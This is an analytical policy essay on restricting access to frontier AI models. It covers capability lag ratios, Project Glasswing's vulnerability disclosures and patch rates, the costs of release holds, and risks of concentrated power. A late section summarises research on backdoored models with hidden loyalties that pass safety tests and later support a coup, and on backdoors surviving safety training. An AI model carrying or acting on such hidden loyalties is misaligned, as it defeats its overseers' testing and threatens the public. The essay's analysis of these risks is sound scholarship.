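The ratio depends on which tasks METR chooses. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That raises the ratio for a one-year lag from about 10 to about 17.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one kind of systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The ratio between two models' horizons is more reliable than the horizons, because an error that multiplies both by the same factor doesn't change it. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the ratio for a one-year gap between about 8 and 13.

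However, equal ratios are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The distortion is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below today's horizons. But METR's 228 tasks at the time included only 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

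Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does, so a score can show that one model is better but not how much better. A ratio of 3.2 therefore describes only the length of the tasks on METR's list. The restricted model might be only slightly more useful in practice, or it might be the first that can do something important.

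There is also evidence that the tests exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. In ordinary office work, the public may therefore lose less from a lag than the table suggests.

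The table is probably a better guide to hacking. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration came mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check hacking attempts, since an attack either works or fails.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose the public model trails by six months, and companies need four months to repair the flaws that the restricted model finds. Attackers, who have only the public model, can then find the same flaws two months after the repairs are finished. If progress doubles in speed, the restricted model finds twice as many flaws each month, and repair teams of the same size need eight months.

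| What officials keep constant | Lag | Ratio | When the repairs are finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the speed-up) | 6 months | 3.2 | 2 months before attackers can find the flaws |
| The lag | 6 months | 10 | 2 months after |
| The ratio | 3 months | 3.2 | 5 months after |
| The defenders' margin | 10 months | 47 | 2 months before |

The figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. Installing a repair in a hospital or a power station takes people's time, and faster AI research does not reduce that time. To keep the same protection, officials would have to hold models back longer, just when each month of delay means a greater loss to the public. They could avoid this if the restricted model also wrote and tested the repairs, which would let the same teams work faster.

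### The longest useful hold

Officials can't lengthen a hold indefinitely, because some developers are outside their control. Suppose they stop all new public releases today. After H months, the public model is H months behind the frontier. Free rivals (developers the rule doesn't bind) start 3 months behind. That is roughly where the Chinese company Moonshot was in general ability in early December.

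Without new public models to copy or use in their research, the rivals lose some further ground. If they lose a fraction *a* of a month for each month of the hold, they trail the frontier by 3 + *a*H months after H months. The public model falls behind theirs once H > 3 + *a*H, or equivalently H > 3/(1 − *a*).

If *a* is 0.5, for example, then after four months the public model is four months behind and the rivals are five months behind. After six months, both are six months behind. After eight, the public model is eight months behind and the rivals only seven, so an American customer would get a better model from abroad. The last column of the table starts from six months, the lower end of the lag that Epoch AI measured in hacking.

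| *a* | What it would mean | Longest hold, starting 3 months behind | Starting 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rivals advance as fast as the frontier on their own | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | On their own, they advance at half that pace | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | On their own, they advance at a quarter of that pace | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | They cannot advance on their own | No limit | No limit |

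If *a* is 0, the restricted model's lead over what anyone can download stays at three months no matter how long the hold lasts. Extending the hold then doesn't help the government, and it harms the country's own citizens more each month.

Nobody has measured *a*, so every figure in the table depends on an assumed value. *a* may also change during a hold. Rivals could spend the first weeks training on answers they had already collected, slow down when those ran out, and later recover as they improved their own research.

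Researchers could narrow the range by training two copies of the same open-weight model, one with a stronger model's answers and one without, and converting the difference in their scores into months of frontier progress. This would measure the value of copying the stronger model's answers, but not of using it as a research assistant.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its latest model is a poor test of whether *a* is above zero, because rivals can still copy OpenAI's and Google's models. A better test would be whether Chinese models improve more slowly than before when all the leading American companies hold back their models at the same time. The longer lag in hacking is only weak evidence that *a* is above zero.

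### How efficiency helps both leaders and followers

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so developers can do more with the same money every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked whether this lets followers catch up. In their model, a developer's money buys an amount of computing that depends on chip prices, and the computing produces a level of performance that depends on the quality of the methods:

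performance = *f*<sub>methods</sub>(*f*<sub>chips</sub>(money))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spender.

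Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $100 million, and the effective computing that a dollar buys doubles every eight months for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level once efficiency has improved tenfold, which takes 27 months. By then the leader's $1 billion also buys ten times as much, so the follower is still 27 months behind and the leader still has ten times as much effective computing. Faster shared progress would shorten the lag without reducing that ratio. If efficiency doubled every four months, for example, the lag would be 13 months.

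A government with the biggest budget could therefore stay ahead indefinitely and still be unable to keep any particular ability to itself permanently. It would be the first to have a model that could break into a given browser, but smaller developers would later build models that could do the same. Such a lead is more useful to a government that wants a military advantage than to one that wants to keep a dangerous ability from criminals.

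The result assumes that everyone has equal access to better chips and methods, that performance depends mainly on computing power, that there is enough training data, and that performance has no ceiling. Where one exists, followers close the gap, as they did with programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can matter a great deal in direct competition. If the restricted model finds 99 of the 100 flaws in a program and the public model finds 95, the ratio is close to one, but the four flaws that only the government knows about could still give it access to every computer that runs the program. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that even defenders with a better model could not stop them.

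In practice, leaders have widened the gap by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some of their methods secret, while theft and open-weight releases narrow it. Spending is still rising steeply. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The real lag is about three months, much shorter than in the example, so either the followers' budgets are closer to the leaders' than ten to one, or copying and shared ideas help them a lot.

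Classification would remove the equal access that the model assumes. A secret project could read everyone else's papers and publish none of its own. It would also have fewer people working on each idea, as GCHQ did.

### Leicht's case that a lockdown could last

Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* makes the most direct argument for a lasting lead. Leicht expects governments to take growing control of frontier AI and dislikes the prospect, but argues that anyone who believes in truly powerful AI "must imagine that lockdown can be stable". The state could use its strongest models to watch developers close behind it, to speed up its own research and widen the gap, and to monitor how people make and use advanced chips.

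The owners of earlier technologies could not use them to protect a monopoly in this way. Leicht writes, "you can’t print your way out of everyone else printing their own pamphlets." He thinks governments failed to contain encryption because it was too elusive to control. AI companies, by contrast, depend on large data centres, enormous investment and the government's goodwill.

The argument is only a paragraph long and includes no estimate of how fast the gap would grow. For the gap to widen, the restricted model would have to speed up its holder's research more than rivals' tools sped up their research. The state would also need to be able to stop the developers it was watching, including those in China.

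### Whether AI speeds up the leader more than its rivals

Pilz and colleagues did not model AI that does AI research, but by late 2026 there was evidence that it had begun to matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

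The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because tests understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

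Whether the gap widens depends on how much rivals speed up too. The table shows where rivals would be after a year if they start three months behind, with a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months.

| Change in pace | Lag after a year | Ratio after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.8 |
| Leader and rivals both go twice as fast | 1.5 months | 1.8 |
| Leader goes twice as fast, rivals 1.4 times | 5.1 months | 7.1 |
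| Leader goes twice as fast, rivals no faster | 7.5 months | 18 |

Open-weight models have shown no steady trend in how many months they trail the frontier, which suggests that rivals have sped up too. If the frontier doubled its pace and rivals still trailed by three months, they must have doubled theirs about three months later. The ratio would still have grown from 1.8 to 3.2, so the gap in ability could grow while the lag in months looked stable.

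Rivals have presumably kept up partly by using good models in their own research, including American ones accessed through resellers. The best reason to think a two-tier regime could widen the gap is that it would deny rivals the strongest of these models, though they would still have their own and the best open-weight ones. The restricted model would also have to be available to the people building its successor, because it would not speed up AI research if only intelligence officers used it.

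How long such a speed-up could continue is disputed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing for training, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, researchers must do four to nine times as much work, the square of the required speed-up in methods.

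New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore puts the present speed-up in labour at perhaps ten times, and it must keep growing to maintain the current pace. The calculation relies on a very simple model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the process as a loop in which better models do more research, adding to the total research effort that produces better models. The recent doubling is evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage of computing to stop extra labour from helping. But Davidson thinks that computing could still become the limit later, and that the evidence "could go either way" on whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. If computing became the limit, a better model would add less to the holder's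 lead, and the lead would depend more on who had the most chips.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models. If only public models are compared, it could look like a single jump when Mythos appeared. Under a two-tier regime, the public could have even less evidence of a widening gap.

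### Policing chips and rivals

Leicht also claims that the state could use AI to police AI. This is most plausible within the United States, because American companies train their models in large data centres that officials can find and regulate. A strong model could help by searching shipping records for smuggled chips or by flagging suspicious patterns of computer use.

China has its own data centres, which American officials can't inspect. The United States might be able to use a model that was good at hacking to find out what Chinese developers were doing, but Leicht doesn't explain how it would then stop them. It could restrict chip exports further, which would slow them. Sabotage would slow them more, but China could retaliate, and Hendrycks and colleagues already expect a secret American project to attract sabotage.

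Efficiency gains also make a fixed ability harder to police. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 1,250 in two years, and a group could hide that many in an ordinary warehouse. A rival trying to match the frontier would still need an enormous data centre, which is hard to hide. Monitoring chips could therefore help a government keep its lead over other great powers long after it could no longer keep today's hacking abilities from smaller groups.

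## What a delay buys and what it costs

A government that can't permanently keep a hacking ability from others may still gain from holding it back for a few months, if defenders use the time to fix the flaws attackers would exploit. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders such a head start in 2026, but they found flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain open-source software could fix them. Holding a model back also costs its developer revenue and prevents customers and allied countries from using it.

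### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She means the period when the models anyone can get lag behind the strongest ones, and people know what attackers will soon be able to do.

The buffer can start before the ability exists, if people can forecast it clearly. Suppose tests in January show that the next models will be able to break into hospital networks. In April a restricted model can do it, and by October so can a model that anyone can download. Hospitals that act on the January tests have nine months to prepare, while those that wait for the restricted model to prove it have six. Toner therefore wants better forecasts as well as later releases.

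Toner distinguishes limits on the frontier from limits on a fixed capability. A frontier limit applies to whatever models are strongest at the time. Training them costs more each year, so few developers can afford it, and they need huge computing centres that officials can find. A fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper over time. It may take a world-class computing centre at first, but she writes that a high-end gaming chip is often enough a couple of years later.

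She imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, trying to keep people from ever getting a given AI capability would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

A short delay avoids most of that, since it only has to last while the ability is still expensive. Toner supports limited efforts to push back the date when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and she values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while. The delay is useful only if people prepare during it, and much of that preparation needs no AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests a large programme to help critical infrastructure operators change their practices, and defensive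 tools built with the best models. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will work. It could be too short, or several threats could arrive at once. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is less hopeful that society could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

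### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that built and maintained software much of the internet depends on. In June it added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

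The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

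Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies usually fix their own software without publishing the details. But they can follow Anthropic's separate search of open-source software on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the first figures published there.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
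|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer, because people at security firms first have to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report. They had reviewed only 6,376 by November and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic says this checking is the step that limits the whole process.

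Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write the fix. Some asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Górny (2026), who packages open-source software, describes the problem of handling such reports in *The next circle of security hell*. Even when a report is valid, the maintainer has to decide how much the flaw matters and whether a proposed fix would break something else.

In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free vulnerability scans. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was still short of people to check what its models found. Projects can ask for unchecked reports, which their maintainers then have to check themselves. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside review.

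### How much the results are worth

Security specialists disagree about the project's value. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic is withholding them because attackers could use them before users have installed the patches.

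VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws as fixed. Just 15 of those were added between early September and early November, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checks these figures against Anthropic's. It explains that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released repairs for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of protection. *Glasswing* also notes that the 94% accuracy rate covers only the flaws that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total.

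Maintainers rate many of the flaws as less serious than Claude does. According to an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. In May the developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings and concluded that only one was a real flaw, with low severity. Later, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low severity, while nine were still pending. Curl is just one project, and an unusually well-tested one, but its results show that the number of flaws found overstates the benefit.

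### Patching times and the length of the delay

Withholding Mythos Preview kept an ability like its own from the public for about five months, until GLM-5.3 appeared. That is long enough to fix a single software flaw. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By industry convention, the finder then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. The two steps take about two months, so a maintainer who received a report by early July could have protected most users before September.

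Few maintainers managed this. The two-week average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. The dashboard allows a better estimate. Even if all 629 patches released by 2 November fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reported flaws, or 61%, would still have been open more than five months later. The true share was probably higher, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported after May.

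This estimate may include reports that didn't describe real flaws, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them. It also misses some repairs that maintainers make without announcing them. Even so, the delay was evidently too short for much of the open-source software involved.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff who could change the code. More engineers might therefore have helped open-source projects more than a stronger model did.

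A restricted model could do some of that work. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos to write repairs and check software before releasing it. If maintainers could trust those repairs, the same five months would protect far more software.

### What happened when others caught up

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came within about three months, but it is from only one company.

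By late 2026 a second Chinese model had reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the open-weight model did about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI had used before. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. Kimi's weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. AISI treats this gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models until similar ones circulate without safeguards.

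Duplicate reports also suggest that the head start was running out. Anthropic had marked two of its findings as duplicates in early September and more than 1,600 by November. VulnCheck had predicted that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the same flaw first. A second finder who reports the flaw helps, but an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The low number could mean that repairs came in time, that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that nobody had noticed other attacks yet. GLM-5.3 had been available for only about two months, so the figure is weak evidence about the longer term.

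A published fix can guide an attacker, as GLM-5.3 showed by building attacks from Firefox fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that open-source projects therefore need to patch and release faster. The 45 days that users traditionally get to install a patch may then be too long. A government could lengthen the delay before a model's public release, but that might not solve the problem, because many users are slow to update.

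### The revenue a developer loses

While a company can't sell its best model, it loses the extra revenue the model would have brought in. Most of its other sales continue, since customers can keep using the older model. If a company has revenue of $5 billion a month and a new flagship model would raise that by a fifth, holding the model back costs it about $1 billion a month.

A permanent release lag costs more than a one-time delay because it affects every new model. Suppose a company's revenue would double each year without the lag, entirely because its models improve. With a one-year lag, it would earn each year what it would otherwise have earned the year before, which is half as much.

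| Length of the hold | Total loss if one model waits | Loss per year if every model waits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 months | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 months | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| 12 months | $12 billion | $30 billion |

The inputs are invented. The last column is also a high estimate, because revenue grows partly as customers find new uses for models they already have. The company could offset some of the loss by using the idle computing capacity to train its next model.

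The loss also depends on what competitors are allowed to sell. If the government holds back only one company's model, that company's customers can move to another American company. Each company loses less if the government holds back all of their models, because customers then have no better model to switch to until foreign ones catch up.

Someone would have to replace the money if companies are to keep training stronger models. Approved customers could pay more, but to make up $3 billion over three months, 200 organisations would have to pay $15 million each, which a large bank could afford but a small water company couldn't. Investors could cover the gap for a while, but they would want a return. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios in June that government control over releases was "hugely bearish", meaning that investors would probably put a lower value on AI companies.

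The remaining option is for the government to pay for a restricted model, as it pays for fighter aircraft, but it would have to replace the revenue from an enormous civilian market. Under the assumptions in the table, compensating one AI company for a three-month hold would cost more than a thousand times what the government paid in 2001 for Ikonos's satellite images of Afghanistan. Under the same assumptions, compensating three companies for a permanent one-year lag would cost $90 billion a year.

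If nobody paid the companies for sales lost during a delay, they would have less to spend on training. The restricted model would then improve more slowly, and the government could lose some of the lead the restriction was meant to protect. Short delays avoid most of this loss because the company can still sell each model while it is nearly new.

### What customers and allies lost in June

The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was short, and Anthropic kept all its other models available. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. In *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Willing (2026) still treated the suspension as a warning to companies that build services on one supplier's model.

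Defenders lost more than ordinary customers, because nothing else on sale was as good at their work. In early June the European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The directive cut off that access within days. Within a week of the directive, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries had signed an open letter asking the American government to lift the restrictions.

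The shutdown mattered to allies partly because many of their institutions were already using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension a further step towards making it normal to cut foreigners off from digital services, and proposed that Europe build more capacity of its own.

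Some European governments were already moving that way. The German Marshall Fund notes that in June France's domestic intelligence service announced it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product. The Fund does not attribute that decision to the shutdown, and it expects Europe to keep using American technology for most commercial purposes. It also found that American and European cybersecurity specialists still trusted each other after years of joint work.

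Losing allies' cooperation could weaken the restrictions themselves. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and the German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI won't work without them. If these countries conclude that Washington may cut them off without warning, they will have less reason to help it limit what China can buy.

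Smaller organisations can lose out even when a restriction works as intended. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the strongest defensive tools. Glasswing has about 200 partners. A partner that makes widely used software protects its customers too, but it can't fix the settings on a hospital's network or replace a school's old computers.

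### Would buyers turn to Chinese models?

When American officials delay American models, they can't also delay Chinese ones. Axios made this point in June when it reported David Sacks's warning against restricting access. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, put it more strongly: "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market."

Use of Chinese open-weight models was already rising. They held several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Axios linked the rise to customers trying to cut their AI costs, so the rise is weak evidence that restrictions drove buyers away.

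Axios also reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity, but later tests did not support that. July results from NIST, the American standards agency, showed that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was much worse than the best models at building attacks. So a customer who wanted the strongest hacking tool still had reason to wait for an American one.

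For other work, the German Marshall Fund notes reports that Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did. A company that switches to one may stay, because moving its software and staff to another model takes effort. A hold of a few weeks gives companies little reason to switch. If officials held every American company's models for longer than Chinese developers needed to catch up, buyers who switched would get a better product as well as a cheaper one.

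### Denying the ability or preparing for it

Supporters of permanent restrictions answer that some abilities should never be sold, whatever that costs the industry. Hendrycks and colleagues would indefinitely keep terrorists from getting models that could help them kill large numbers of people, because a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions and enough people would try. Toner accepts this account of the danger but disagrees that only strict, lasting denial can manage it.

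The case for withholding a capability is stronger in biology than in hacking. Developers can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but there is no equally fast way to protect people from a new virus. If a vaccine takes a year to develop, six months' notice of the general danger may not help much. A permanent restriction could be worthwhile despite serious drawbacks, even if it kept the capability from only some attackers.

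Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that adversaries can match frontier models within months, so denying them access can delay them by only a few months. They therefore consider resilience, or preparing for when those restrictions fail, more urgent than strengthening the restrictions. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and would fund security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids that can't afford their own.

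They also expect denial to spread. To enforce it fully, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers may work. They ask supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still undo the system, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences.

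Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders can cope, citing fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long been better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them, yet they ended up helping defenders more because defenders have better access to their own systems. But a fuzzer mostly produces crashes, which an expert has to turn into an attack. GLM-5.3 can build the whole attack, so the number of people able to attack could grow much faster than it did with fuzzers.

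Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time if governments did it well, and that limiting access may help in the short run. In practice, this is close to Toner's position. Their main disagreement is with people who want access to stay limited.

### How fast defences improve

Much of the dispute depends on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that a new model exposes. Suppose they fix half of the remaining weaknesses in each fixed period. The table shows how many would be left when the model's abilities became widely available.

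| Time to close half | Open after a 5-month delay | Open after a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 2% |
| 7½ months | 63% | 33% |
| 5 years | 94% | 87% |

The first row might describe a company with its own engineers, for which a short delay is clearly worth having and a longer one adds little. The second row matches the most favourable reading of the open-source reports from May. A five-month delay leaves most of the flaws open, so defenders would gain a lot from a longer delay or more help with repairs. The last row might describe old equipment in power stations, or countries without stocks of vaccines and masks, where even a year's delay would mostly postpone the danger.

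Defenders may be fixing flaws faster. The German Marshall Fund reports that average repair times for software fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread. If repair times halved again, the open-source projects in the second row would have about 40% of their flaws unfixed after five months instead of 63%. But the models are also finding more flaws, and faster repairs won't reduce the backlog if new reports arrive faster than developers can fix them.

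Supporters of permanent restrictions also have to show that a model able to help make a biological weapon won't become cheap within a few years, or that governments could control it once it is cheap. Both are hard to show because computing keeps getting cheaper. Laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA are easier to control, and Kapoor and Narayanan would screen them whether or not AI was involved.

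The case for resilience also has a weakness, because someone has to fund the work and do it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at the slow coordination resilience requires, and that restricting a few companies looks attractive partly because the president can do it alone. The June 2026 order had the same weakness, since it provided no new money for the hospitals and banks it was meant to help.

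## What changes when only the state and its partners hold the strongest model

Officials with a much stronger model than anyone else has could use it against citizens, courts and political opponents. People outside the government would also know less about what the strongest AI can do and how it misbehaves.

### How a small group could use exclusive access

Seizing power normally takes many people, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the government running. When senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, the attempt collapsed in three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

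*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation, which protects against coups. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI project could train models with a hidden loyalty, so that military robots pass safety tests and later carry out a coup. A few senior people could also gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing weapons, and use it to increase their power until nobody could stop them.

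A two-tier regime deliberately restricts access to the strongest model, which would make hidden loyalties harder to find because fewer people could examine it. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested a simple version of the problem by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a model sees a secret trigger, in open-weight models of several sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but when it was unknown, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes.

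Spying on opponents would be much easier than staging a coup. Suppose an interior ministry's model finds four flaws in a phone's software that the public model misses. The ministry could use them to read the messages of judges, journalists and opposition leaders, and the phone's maker could not find the flaws with any AI it was allowed to buy. A court could order the ministry to stop only if somebody noticed the spying.

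Governments have had secret advantages before, such as the NSA's lead of several years in parts of cryptography, and no president used that lead to overthrow Congress. But the agency's work took thousands of employees, and any of them could refuse or go to a newspaper, as the contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013. A model that did their jobs would remove most of the people who could refuse or leak. The AI of late 2026 can't replace an army, and Davidson and colleagues mostly discuss systems well beyond it, but reading millions of intercepted messages is much easier to automate.

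### One party as a trusted partner

Exclusive access could distort politics even if nobody broke the law. In a hypothetical case Conner described for the Center for American Progress, only one party secretly becomes a trusted partner before an election. If that party's model was six months ahead, it could complete tasks about three times as long as the other party's model could, at the pace METR measured. The favoured party could use its model to search decades of an opponent's votes and speeches, write campaign software, or secure its own network while the other party relied on weaker tools.

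There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not have ruled it out in 2026, because OpenAI did not name its early GPT-5.6 customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for places in the trusted partner programme and confusion outside the administration about how it worked.

Officials who control releases could also influence what models tell people. Conner notes that President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and can easily imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before approving its release. This would affect far more people than the choice of partners, because it would change the public model. Conner's employer is a left-leaning think tank that opposes the administration, but a president of either party could misuse a secret approval process in the same way.

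Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest systems among several independent bodies. In a two-tier regime, Congress, the courts and agencies' internal watchdogs could have access to the restricted model alongside the president's departments. A congressional committee could then use it to check a surveillance program's code or look for errors in an agency's account of a failed operation. Davidson and his colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, much as the NSA requires two encryption products from different manufacturers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not affect every system.

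Sharing the model with other government bodies, such as Congress, would add a risk of leaks, and those bodies would also need enough computing power to use it. If the executive branch could run 100,000 copies and Congress could run 50, the executive could do 2,000 times as much work with the same model.

### Elected governments and private companies

Some people are more worried about companies having the strongest models. The question came up early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, reacted by arguing that a defence company that overrides elected leaders on whom it works with wants a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon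 Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*).

Sam Altman took a similar view, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He put a democratically elected government above "unelected private companies". But he also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, and said the government's dispute with Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". A commentary in Tech Policy Press uses the term "reverse regulation" for companies dictating how public institutions may use a critical technology. Its writer accepts that such conditions are usually legal, but has doubts about letting companies settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

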